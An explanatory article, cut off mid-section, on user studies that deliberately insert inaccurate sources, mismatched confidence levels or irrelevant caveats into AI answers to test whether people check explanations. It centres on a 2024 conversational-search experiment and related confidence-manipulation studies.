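# Deliberately Noisy Explanations in User Studies of Reliance on AI

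## What a deliberately noisy explanation is and what it tests

In user studies of AI, a noisy explanation is one in which researchers have deliberately made one or more parts inaccurate or irrelevant. Participants see an AI system's answer to a question along with supporting information, such as a source or a confidence level. The researchers then measure whether flaws in that information make people rate the answer lower, trust the system less or stop following it. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) used the term in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, an experiment on conversational search, in which a system replies to a question with a few sentences instead of a list of links.

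Designers attach explanations to AI answers partly because they hope people will use them to catch mistakes. To do so, people must check the explanation, which means comparing a part of it with the answer, the evidence or their own knowledge before using that part. People who check should notice a faulty part and discount it.

One of the queries that Łajewska and colleagues used was "What was the US reaction to the Black Lives Matter movement?" Suppose the system replies, correctly, that the movement drew mass protests and broad public support and also met strong opposition. The same reply can then appear in three versions:

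- (a) with a confidence level of 5 out of 5 and a link to a passage that describes both the support and the opposition;
- (b) with the same link and a confidence level of 1 out of 5;
- (c) with the same link, a confidence level of 5 out of 5, and a warning that the sources may be out of date, although the real difficulty with the question is that it is controversial.

The answer stays the same, so if people treat (b) or (c) differently from (a), the explanation is responsible. Łajewska and colleagues created their noisy explanations in much the same way. They gave good replies a confidence score of 4 or 5 and flawed replies a 1 or 2, then swapped these scores in the noisy versions. For a controversial topic, their noisy warning was about an ambiguous question or an old source.

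### The parts of an explanation, and what noise is not

The three versions differ in single explanation components, the separable parts of what the AI outputs about its answer. Four components recur in this literature. They are a reason, a source, a confidence level and a caveat, which states a limitation or possible flaw (some papers call it a "limitation"). A reason can be false or irrelevant to the answer, and a source can be on topic without supporting the answer. Confidence is mismatched when it is low for a correct answer or high for an incorrect one. This disrupts calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. An irrelevant caveat warns about a problem that the answer or question does not have, as in version (c).

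The word "explanation" has two uses. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use it for the supporting details that a language model such as ChatGPT gives for its answer. These details give reasons why the answer is right, but they don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. Noise in this kind of explanation is a false or irrelevant statement about the subject. Much of the older work in explainable AI uses the word for an account of how the model works, such as a heat map marking the parts of an X-ray that drove a diagnosis, and adding noise to the map misrepresents the model.

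An answer can be separated quite cleanly from its justification. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) prepared four replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas by crossing two recommendations with two reasons. An advisor could tell a parent to take a promotion because the money will support the children, or to turn it down because a bigger offer may come later. Annotators who had not seen the intended labels had to identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time. The 121 participants most often (40% of choices) preferred to consult the advisor that shared their values and recommended the opposite decision. The study did not test noisy explanations, since none of the reasons was false, but it does show that people respond to the reason separately from the recommendation.

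A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information, such as "the system chose this answer because it was the best match". A noisy explanation gives information that is wrong or irrelevant. A deceptive explanation aims to persuade someone of something false, whereas researchers who add noise have no stake in whether participants believe it. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) formally models a deceiver who alters a model's decisions and explanations to serve their own objective.

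Real systems also produce faulty explanations by accident. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists explanations that change while the data and the model stay the same, and unfaithful or overly complex ones that lead people to distrust good outputs. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) separates failures of the model, which can be confidently wrong, from failures of the method that generates the explanation. A deliberately noisy explanation may look just like one of these on the screen, but the researchers know where the fault is because they put it there.

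### Trust, usefulness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which Park and colleagues describe as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Perceived usefulness is also self-reported; Łajewska and colleagues had participants rate on a four-point scale whether a reply "was useful for completing my task". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's answer, whatever the person says about it. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI answers, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones.

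How much people trust a system does not always match how they use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice. Another person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

Kim and colleagues found that adding sources to a wrong answer can make it seem better justified while making people less likely to agree with it. Their 308 participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. When Theta gave a wrong answer without supporting text, adding clickable sources raised participants' rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale and lowered agreement with the answer from 78.2% to 68.2%.

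Counting how often people follow the AI does not measure discrimination, the ability to tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones apart from any general tendency to accept or reject them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ reliably between correct and incorrect advice. The gain on correct advice was therefore no evidence that explanations improved discrimination.

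Agreement can also be a coincidence, since the person might have given the same answer unaided. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis have participants answer first, then see the AI's answer, then decide again. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counts only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first choice. People without AI experience who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

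### Four cells and three kinds of user

Crossing the answer (correct or incorrect) with the explanation (accurate or noisy) gives four cells. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) names a similar set of combinations in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays with AI advice. It calls a good explanation "convincing" when the advice is correct and "misleading" when the advice is incorrect. A poor explanation is "confusing" when the advice is correct and "revealing" when the advice is incorrect, because its faults help expose the error. In one confusing case, the AI correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) but gave a poor explanation, and participants did worse than they did without any explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) uses the term "white-box paradox" for the harm that occurs when inadequate explanations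 lead people to refuse correct advice or misleading ones draw them into mistakes.

These labels fit reasons better than they fit confidence. A nonsensical reason beside a wrong answer may help the reader notice the error, but mismatched confidence gives a wrong answer a high number, which makes the error more convincing. To predict which way a noisy explanation will sway people, we therefore need to know which component is noisy and what people do with it.

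Users' confidence, for example, may depend on how they treat the explanation. One user might ignore it and judge the answer on its own. Another might take it at face value. A third might check it against knowledge or evidence they have.

| Cell | Ignores the explanation | Takes it at face value | Checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, high confidence (accurate) | Decides as if there were no explanation | Accepts | Accepts |
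| Correct answer, low confidence (noisy) | Decides as if there were no explanation | Doubts or rejects: under-reliance | Accepts, and discounts the confidence level |
| Incorrect answer, low confidence (accurate) | Decides as if there were no explanation | Doubts or rejects, rightly | Rejects |
| Incorrect answer, high confidence (noisy) | Decides as if there were no explanation | Accepts: over-reliance | Rejects, and discounts the confidence level |

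Noisy confidence levels change the behaviour only of users who take explanations at face value. Users who ignore the confidence level or check it will make the same decision whether the display shows 5 out of 5 or 1 out of 5. However, those who check should accept correct answers far more often than incorrect ones, while those who ignore the explanation can do so only as far as their own knowledge allows.

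The choice of questions therefore matters a good deal. Łajewska and colleagues picked topics that people in a preliminary survey reported knowing, so that participants would have the background to judge the replies. Kim and colleagues instead kept 12 questions that fewer than half of their pilot participants had answered correctly. Familiar questions make checking possible, but people who already know the answer can seem to have checked the explanation without looking at it. With obscure questions, people who want to check an answer have little to use except any source provided with it.

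An irrelevant caveat makes the problem worse. In version (c) of the Black Lives Matter item, a person who ignores the explanation misses the warning about outdated sources and may well accept the answer. A person who checks the explanation reads the warning, sees that the age of the sources is not the issue with this question, and also accepts the answer. If acceptance is the same with and without the caveat, researchers can't tell from the acceptance figures whether participants were inattentive or read carefully. Comparing the irrelevant caveat with a relevant one, about controversy, is even less informative. Someone who takes warnings at face value becomes more cautious under either caveat, so when the answer is correct, each of the three kinds of user could accept it as often with one caveat as with the other.

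Lower ratings are similarly ambiguous. A person who believes a confidence level of 1 will probably find a correct answer less useful, and a person who sees that the level is wrong and blames the system for it may too.

Telling these users apart requires further measures, such as ratings of single components or records of which sources people opened. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that partly does this. It crossed correct and incorrect AI verdicts with high and low certainty, so some correct verdicts were deliberately shown with low certainty. For every claim, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They separately rated the explanation's usefulness and reported what they had based their decision on: the verdict, the certainty, the explanation, the evidence or their own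 knowledge. Such self-reports are fallible, but they at least separate participants who saw a component and set it aside from those who never looked at it.

People also move between the columns of the table. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose between relying on the AI, doing the task alone and verifying the AI's answer, and tend towards whichever gives the most benefit for the effort. In their experiments, people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, where following an explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. On this account, some null results in the literature may reflect explanations that took nearly as much work to verify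 as the task took to do, and a participant who ignores a noisy component in one experiment might check it in another.

Some people also notice a fault and explain it away. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that most participants who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation did not immediately doubt the decision but tried to reconcile the two. These participants behave like people who never read the explanation, even though they noticed the fault.

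### Why researchers do not wait for natural errors

AI systems make many mistakes on their own, and a study could collect them. Kim and colleagues did this with inconsistencies, meaning statements within one explanation that cannot all be true. They found inconsistencies in 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers and in none of the 12 for correct answers. A study that depended on these errors would have had no correct answers with flawed explanations. Those cases show whether people disregard a flaw in the explanation or reject the answer because of it.

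Natural faults in explanations also tend to occur alongside wrong answers. Kayser and colleagues used their model's own errors and had three radiologists rate the explanations. Incorrect advice generally came with far less accurate explanations, so the researchers annotated 160 cases, selected 80 to spread explanation quality more evenly, and adjusted for the remaining correlation in their statistical model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that explanations from different methods are also hard to compare, because the methods differ in visual appearance, sparsity and complexity, any of which could account for a difference in how people perform.

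By adding the fault by hand, researchers can create items that differ only in the component under study. Baer and colleagues simulated both their data and their classifier, so they knew exactly which stretch of each graph determined the classification. They then highlighted a region that overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Their 200 participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

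Because researchers control the fault, they also know in advance what the right response is. In the navigation studies of *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), every incorrect suggestion pointed directly opposite the correct direction, and participants knew this from the start. Anyone who recognised a bad "go left" could infer that right was the best move, and many participants picked up this rule. That made their choices easy to score, but people who spot an error outside a laboratory can rarely infer the correct answer from it.

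Artificial faults make a study less realistic. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, and the reviewers doubt that people treat such systems quite as they would a real one. The size of the fault also limits what a study can show. Łajewska and colleagues meant their noisy caveats to be easy to spot for anyone who read the question and the reply carefully. Participants who miss such an obvious fault would probably miss a subtle one, but those who catch it may still miss the smaller errors that real systems make.

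## The 2024 conversational search experiment

A three-sentence conversational reply leaves out much of what a list of links would show, such as where the information comes from and how much of it there is. Łajewska and colleagues investigated whether adding a source, a confidence level and a caveat to each answer could make up for this loss, and what happens when those additions are wrong.

The researchers wrote by hand what a system would display if it could estimate its own confidence or detect its own limitations. They assumed that such a system existed and did not build one.

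### Making the answers and explanations

The questions came from TREC CAsT, a benchmark for conversational search systems. The team began with 20 difficult questions, according to *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (Łajewska, 2025), the doctoral thesis that reprints the study. Some had little coverage in the document collection, which makes factual errors more likely, and others concerned complex or controversial topics, where answers are more likely to be incomplete or one-sided. The team kept the ten that scored highest in its preliminary survey of topic familiarity.

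One of the researchers wrote two answers to each question. The "perfect" answer summarised the best passages in the search results. The "imperfect" answer was the same text, altered to contain factual errors, favour one point of view or cover only one aspect of a complex subject.

The source appeared in a box that participants could expand to read the paragraph the answer was based on, with the relevant parts highlighted and a link to the full web page. In the noisy version, the box contained the opening passage of the Wikipedia page on the general topic, which did not support the answer. The researchers intended this to test how diligently people verify sources, but they do not report how many participants opened the box.

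The noisy versions swapped the confidence levels of perfect and imperfect answers. The researchers never used a confidence level of 3 out of 5, because it is ambiguous, or 0, because a system with no confidence should report that it found no answer.

Both relevant and irrelevant caveats came from a list of possible problems. A topic may be controversial, a source may be out of date or have a commercial interest, and a question may be ambiguous or call for speculation.

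Half of the conditions with explanations used a visual display, with confidence as a set of bars like those for phone signal and the caveat as a warning message. The other half used text at the end of the answer, with confidence as a percentage. The source looked the same in both. This gave ten conditions:

| Condition | Answer | Source | Confidence | Caveat | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Perfect | Supports the answer | 4–5 | None | 1 visual, 2 textual |
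| 3 and 4 | Imperfect | Supports the answer | 1–2 | Relevant | 3 visual, 4 textual |
| 5 and 6 | Perfect | On topic, no support | 1–2 | Irrelevant | 5 visual, 6 textual |
| 7 and 8 | Imperfect | On topic, no support | 4–5 | Irrelevant | 7 visual, 8 textual |
| 9 | Perfect | None | None | None | – |
| 10 | Imperfect | None | None | None | – |

Conditions 1 and 2 had no caveat because their answers had no flaws to warn about, which makes it harder to compare accurate caveats with noisy ones.

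### What each participant did

Each participant took part in one condition and saw all ten questions in random order. Someone in condition 6 therefore read ten good answers, all with low stated confidence, and never saw a bad answer or a high confidence level for comparison.

For each question, participants first reported how familiar they were with the topic, how much it interested them and how likely they were to search for it. They then read the answer, picked the best summary of it from three sentences as an attention check, and rated it on twelve four-point scales. After the tenth question, they rated each explanation component once, reporting how far the answers were supported, how far the assistant had helped them realise the answers' limitations, and how far they were aware of its confidence.

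The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in December 2023 and January 2024. They paid $4 per accepted submission. They discarded 113 of the 273 submissions for failed attention checks, which left 160 participants, 16 in each condition. Of these participants, 148 reported having at least a bachelor's degree. Łajewska acknowledges that such workers may not represent the people who use conversational search.

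The group size was based on a pilot with 15 workers, which suggested that 16 would be enough to detect an effect of explanation quality on usefulness. All three pilot conditions used imperfect answers, so the pilot did not show how noise affects ratings of good answers.

### What noise did to ratings of the answers

Noisy explanations made answers seem less useful, but Łajewska and colleagues classify the effect as small. Average usefulness ratings stayed at about 3 or higher out of 4. The table below gives p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. The researchers treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. The p-values for noise are based on the eight conditions with explanations, and those for answer quality are based on all ten.

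| Rating | Noisy or accurate explanation | Perfect or imperfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | below 0.001 | 0.156 |
| Relevance | 0.006 | 0.176 |
| Correctness | 0.256 | 0.003 |
| Completeness | 0.002 | 0.745 |
| Comprehensiveness | below 0.001 | 0.846 |
| Conciseness | 0.122 | 0.374 |
| Serendipity | 0.319 | 0.093 |
| Coherence | 0.003 | 0.217 |
| Factuality | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| Fairness | below 0.001 | 0.924 |
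| Readability | 0.014 | 0.881 |
| Satisfaction | 0.007 | 0.638 |

Noise affected eight of the twelve ratings, including some that have little to do with the faults. For example, participants rated readability by whether the answer "is fluently written", which does not depend on whether a Wikipedia passage supports the answer. People who form a worse overall impression of an answer may rate it lower on many scales, so the breadth of the effect does not mean that participants identified the faults.

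Noise in the explanations had no overall effect on ratings of correctness or factuality. The researchers conclude that people seem to judge whether an answer is factually correct independently of the quality of its explanation. The correctness ratings are better evidence for this because they differed between perfect and imperfect answers, which shows that they were sensitive to a real difference in quality. Factuality ratings did not change even when the answers contained planted errors, so that scale may not have been sensitive enough to detect any difference.

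The same result is hard to reconcile with another of the researchers' conclusions, that users are unable to detect factual errors or biases in the information. Participants' correctness ratings varied with answer quality, but their fairness ratings did not, even though some imperfect answers presented only one side of a controversy. In earlier experiments in Łajewska's thesis, people showed the opposite pattern and were better at noticing missing viewpoints than factual errors. One possible reason is that nobody in the 2024 study saw both kinds of answer, so a reader who would have preferred a balanced answer to a one-sided one could not compare them.

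Answers with no explanation received the highest usefulness ratings, whether the answers were perfect or imperfect. The paper's claim that high-quality explanations increase usefulness therefore holds only in comparison with noisy explanations. The researchers suggest that explanations either clutter the answer or make people more critical of it. The difference matters because a designer who wants people to catch mistakes would want explanations to make them more critical of bad answers.

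Whether explanations were displayed as text or visually made no detectable difference to usefulness (p = 0.872). On average, visual explanations did somewhat better when they were accurate, and textual ones when they were noisy. The caption to the chart of averages calls all the differences shown significant, which conflicts with the test result.

### Ratings of the components, and familiarity with the topic

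Of the three component ratings, only the one for confidence was reliably lower when explanations were noisy (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.097 for sources and p = 0.088 for caveats). People in the noisy conditions reported being less aware of the assistant's confidence, but they may not have noticed that it was wrong. Source ratings did fall when there was no source, so participants noticed whether the system gave a source more readily than whether the source supported the answer.

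These tests have a statistical problem. Participants rated each component once, after the tenth question, yet the paper also tests whether the component ratings varied from question to question, and all three of those tests give a p-value of 1.0. Copying each person's single rating into ten rows of data, one per question, would produce that result because every question would have the same average. If the researchers did this, the analysis counted each participant ten times and its p-values for the components are too small. The two null results would remain null after a correction, but the confidence result might be weaker than it looks.

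The source ratings add to this concern. They differed between the visual and textual displays (p below 0.001), although the source looked identical in both. Łajewska and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the question, which asked whether answers were "supported" and never mentioned sources, so participants could have been thinking of the confidence level or the answer itself. But chance differences between the groups of participants would also look significant if each person were counted ten times.

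The answer ratings have a milder version of the problem. Each participant gave a separate usefulness rating for each of ten questions, but one person's ratings are not independent, since some people give high marks to everything. A model that accounted for this would give more trustworthy p-values than the paper's one-way and two-way analyses of variance.

The researchers found no significant interaction between topic familiarity and explanation quality for usefulness (p = 0.155) or satisfaction (p = 0.671). If people check explanations against what they already know, noise should lower usefulness more for those unfamiliar with the topic. Someone who knows that an answer is right can disregard a low confidence level that a newcomer to the topic would have little reason to doubt. The study may have included too few unfamiliar readers to reveal a difference, because the researchers chose well-known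 topics and participants reported being rather familiar with them.

Topic familiarity interacted with noise in the ratings of all three components (each p below 0.001), and with answer quality in the ratings of confidence (p = 0.005) and caveats (p below 0.001). The researchers suggest that people who do not know a topic need good explanations to verify an answer. However, they do not report the direction of the interactions, so readers cannot tell whether knowledgeable participants rated noisy components lower or higher than others did. Participants also reported their familiarity with each topic separately but rated each component only once for the whole session, so the interactions can't show that people caught faults on the topics they knew.

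### What participants wrote about the explanations

The researchers also asked participants to explain their component ratings, and 18 of the 160 wrote that caveats and confidence levels had helped them understand the limits of the system or its answers. Participants in both accurate and noisy conditions wrote this. In condition 6, where the caveats were irrelevant, one participant wrote that it had been helpful for the assistant to acknowledge limitations such as bias in the questions.

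A participant in condition 8 correctly reported that the assistant's confidence ranged from 80% to 100% and called this a "transparency measure". The answers in that condition contained errors, omissions or bias, but the participant did not mention in the comment that this conflicted with the high confidence. In condition 5, where good answers came with low confidence, another participant called the confidence indicators helpful for judging how reliable the information was.

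No participant mentioned that the noisy sources failed to support the answers, but four said that three sentences and a single source might not be enough. Three were unsure how to interpret the confidence levels or caveats. One noticed the bars but could not tell how the assistant arrived at its confidence.

Łajewska and colleagues infer from the comments that people are unlikely to identify flaws in explanations. The comments make it plausible that many participants took the components at face value, but the questions asked how well the explanations worked, not whether anything in them was wrong. A participant who noticed one bad source among ten might not have thought it worth mentioning, and one who never opened a source would have had nothing to report. Much of the praise is also so general that a participant could have written it without comparing any explanation with its answer.

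### Three faults at once

In every noisy condition, the source, confidence level and caveat were all wrong together. If usefulness ratings fall between condition 1 and condition 5, any one of the three or some combination could be the cause. The unsupportive source gives the reader less relevant information, low confidence makes a good answer look doubtful, and an irrelevant caveat adds a sentence to read for no benefit. Each of these could lower the rating even if the participant doesn't recognise that a component is faulty.

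The separate component ratings do not solve the problem, because people who gave the confidence level a low rating had also seen a poor source and an irrelevant caveat, and either could have influenced their opinion of the whole display. The source could still have affected usefulness even though there was no clear effect on source ratings.

The researchers write that testing all combinations of component, quality and display would have been unfeasible. Each of the three components can be accurate or noisy, which gives eight versions of the explanation. With two kinds of answer and two displays, that makes 32 conditions, or 512 participants at 16 per condition. A smaller design could still have separated the components. With a single display, the researchers could have compared a fully accurate explanation with three versions that each had one fault, either a noisy source, mismatched confidence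 or an irrelevant caveat. Crossing these four versions with perfect and imperfect answers takes eight conditions, as many as the study devoted to explanations. This design would show which faults matter by themselves, though not how they combine.

The study estimates how people might rate a response with several errors at once. This is useful because a real system that retrieves the wrong passage may also report inaccurate confidence and warn about the wrong thing. Because the study combines these errors, designers can't use it to decide which component to fix first.

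### The missing interaction

The eight conditions with explanations include every combination of perfect or imperfect answer and accurate or noisy explanation. Comparing them could show whether noise affects perfect and imperfect answers differently, which would be the study's closest test of checking. Łajewska and colleagues plot average usefulness separately for perfect and imperfect answers but report no test of this interaction. Their two-way analyses cover only interactions with the question and with topic familiarity, and the thesis reports the same tests.

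The omission matters because noise in the confidence level can lower ratings of perfect answers and raise ratings of imperfect ones. In a hypothetical example, participants believe the displayed confidence level and rate usefulness at 3.6 when it is high and 3.2 when it is low. With accurate explanations, perfect answers get 3.6 and imperfect answers get 3.2, for an average of 3.4. Noisy explanations reverse the two ratings but leave the average at 3.4, so comparing the averages would show no effect even though every rating changed.

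This undermines the study's most promising result, that noise did not affect correctness ratings. Participants may have judged correctness from the answer alone, as the researchers suppose. Or low displayed confidence may have made good answers seem less correct while high displayed confidence made bad answers seem more correct, and the two effects cancelled out. Participants cannot have relied only on the displayed confidence, because they would then have rated perfect and imperfect answers alike, and they did not. But a mixture of judging the answer and trusting the display would fit the published figures.

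The drop in usefulness needs a different explanation. If participants had believed the confidence levels, and low confidence had hurt good answers as much as high confidence helped bad ones, average usefulness would not have fallen. There are three possible explanations, and only the first involves checking. Participants may have noticed the mismatch between confidence and answer quality and held it against the system. They may have reacted more strongly to an unexpected warning than to unearned reassurance. Or the source and the caveat may have lowered usefulness.

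Testing the interaction between noise and answer quality would help narrow down the explanation. If noise lowered usefulness ratings for perfect answers and raised them for imperfect ones, participants were probably following the confidence level. If it lowered both by about the same amount, a general dislike of the noisy displays would be more likely, although participants could have disliked them because they recognised the faults or because they found the displays less helpful. The researchers have published their answers, explanations, participants' comments and analysis scripts. Anyone with the individual ratings could run the test without recruiting new participants.

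### Ratings without decisions

The experiment did not measure reliance, because participants only read answers and rated them. They did not choose whether to accept an answer, bet money on it or use it to solve a problem. Even the usefulness scale, which refers to "completing my task", is hard to interpret because participants had no task beyond reading and rating. A low rating might mean "I would not use this" or "I would use this, though the extra information was annoying".

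The study's design also rules out a measure of each person's discrimination, since every participant saw either ten perfect answers or ten imperfect ones.

Later work shows that people's impressions can differ from their performance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants verified AI-generated answers using a full PDF, passages retrieved from it or an explanation written by a language model. Both the passages and the explanations made people faster than the PDF alone, and their confidence remained high. But the explanations also made them rely more on the AI's answers and made them worse at detecting incorrect ones, which a questionnaire about confidence would not have revealed.

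No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 noise manipulation with a measure of reliance. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had participants choose the more trustworthy of two answers, with and without explanations, rather than rate them, but did not compare accurate explanations with noisy ones. A replication would need to mix good and bad answers within each session and have participants decide whether to use each one. It would also need to make one component noisy at a time, perhaps starting with the confidence level, the only component whose own rating clearly changed with noise.

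## Confidence that contradicts the answer

Researchers can falsify a confidence level on its own more easily than a source or a caveat, because they can change one number or phrase and leave the rest of the screen the same. Several experiments have varied confidence without adding the other faults used in the 2024 search study, and most recorded people's decisions as well as their ratings.

### Ways of making confidence wrong

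Language models are often miscalibrated even when researchers don't manipulate their confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the confidence of two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, on multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. Both models were overconfident, but their confidence was still informative. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time.

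Mismatched confidence can remove this information or turn it round, and the usual measure of miscalibration does not register the difference. That measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

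ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose half of an AI's answers are on familiar topics, where it is right 80% of the time, and half are on unfamiliar topics, where it is right 60% of the time.

| Display | Confidence on familiar topics | Confidence on unfamiliar topics | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| Inflated by 20 points | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |
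| Swapped | 60% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Assigned at random | 80% or 60% | 80% or 60% | 0.1 |

The inflated and swapped displays have the same calibration error, but the inflated one still gives the better answers higher numbers. Users can subtract 20 points once they learn that the inflated levels are too high, and they can read the swapped levels backwards if they notice the swap and it is consistent. Random levels have a smaller calibration error than either, but they carry no information about which answers to trust.

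Łajewska and colleagues used a swap. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues scripted an AI whose confidence fitted its advice on some puzzles and contradicted it on others, so neither always trusting the labels nor always reading them backwards would have worked on every puzzle. Steyvers and colleagues changed words instead of numbers, prompting models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer. They showed each question in all three wordings, each to different people, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right, as in the last row of the table.

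Uniformly inflating the AI's confidence is the mildest of these manipulations, and it may even help. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. People do not take probabilities quite at face value, so exaggeration can correct for a habit of underweighting the AI's advice. A swap has no such benefit, because it pushes people towards the worse answers.

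### What a low number does to belief

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right. In normal use, it shows low confidence beside 96 of the right answers (12%) and 120 of the 200 wrong ones (60%). The likelihood ratio of low confidence is 12% divided by 60%, or 0.2, so a right answer is one-fifth as likely as a wrong one to be shown with low confidence.

Researchers now put a low level beside an answer that is in fact correct. Anna knows nothing about the topic and takes the level at face value. Before seeing it, she would put the odds that the answer is right at 800 to 200, or 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio:

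4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.8) ≈ 44%

Ben sees the same screen but also compares the answer with what he knows. His checks come out in favour of 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A favourable check therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33:

0.8 × 2.33 ≈ 1.87, and 1.87 ÷ (1 + 1.87) ≈ 65%

If both of them accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong, Anna rejects a correct answer and Ben keeps it.

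The number influenced Ben too. His check alone would have left him about 90% sure, so the low level made him 25 percentage points less sure, even though his decision stayed the same. A questionnaire would probably record a lower rating from both of them, and only a measure of reliance would show the difference between them.

The same check is much less effective against a confident error. This AI shows high confidence on 88% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so high confidence has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 and raises the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 8.8. If Ben's check counts against the answer, the odds fall to about 3.8. He still thinks there is a 79% chance that the answer is right, so he accepts the wrong answer even though he checked it. To reject it, he would need a check that fails wrong answers at least nine times as often as right ones. Over-reliance on a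 confident error is therefore poor evidence that someone did not check, at least when the AI is usually right.

The calculation assumes that Ben's check does not depend on the display. Real users may look harder for faults when they see a low number. It also assumes that people reject anything below 50%, but the sensible cut-off depends on their alternatives. In a pilot for the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people working alone chose the right answer from five options only about 26% of the time. Someone with those odds would do better to accept an answer that has a 44% chance of being right.

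### Logic puzzles with scripted confidence

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with its stated confidence (high, moderate or low), and could then change their choice. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was calibrated on eight puzzles, meaning high when the suggestion was right and low when it was wrong. It was miscalibrated on seven and moderate on five. The first three puzzles contained no wrong or miscalibrated advice, so that participants would not lose trust in the system immediately.

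Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). The researchers also computed two odds ratios. Automation bias compares how often people whose first answer was right gave it up after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice with how often they took it. For both, a value of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common.

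| AI's confidence | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

The paper presents calibration and confidence as two influences on reliance, but their automation-bias figures are necessarily identical, because wrong advice counts as calibrated when its confidence is low and miscalibrated when its confidence is high. The conservatism figures are nearly identical for the same reason. In the experiment, people tended to follow high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. This helped them on the calibrated puzzles, but on the miscalibrated ones it cancelled almost all the benefit of having an AI that was right twice as often as they were.

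Some of the difference may come from the puzzles. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so each comparison between confidence levels is also a comparison between different puzzles. Automation bias was lowest at moderate confidence, although people who follow the label should have given up right answers more often there than at low confidence. The intervals for those two figures overlap, so this could be chance, but people may also have kept their answers on the moderate puzzles for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that question difficulty and learning may have affected the results. They could have ruled out difficulty by showing half the participants the opposite label on each puzzle.

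Difficulty alone still doesn't easily explain the size of the effect on correct advice. When the AI's answer had a low confidence label, the odds were about six to one that people who had started with a wrong answer would reject the AI's correct one. They were rejecting help on problems they usually got wrong. Anna's decision in the worked example seems to be common when people have little to check an answer against.

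### Fact-checking with the evidence one click away

People can resist a misleading number more easily if they can look up the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the fact-checking experiment described earlier, in which participants either used an AI's verdict on a claim or chose to do more research. Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims taken from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim, they could click on boxes to reveal two evidence documents.

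The researchers computed the certainty figures by running an open language model on many claims and measuring how evenly it spread probability between "true" and "false". They then selected claims so that correct and incorrect verdicts each appeared with certainty above and below 50%. One group of participants saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the figure.

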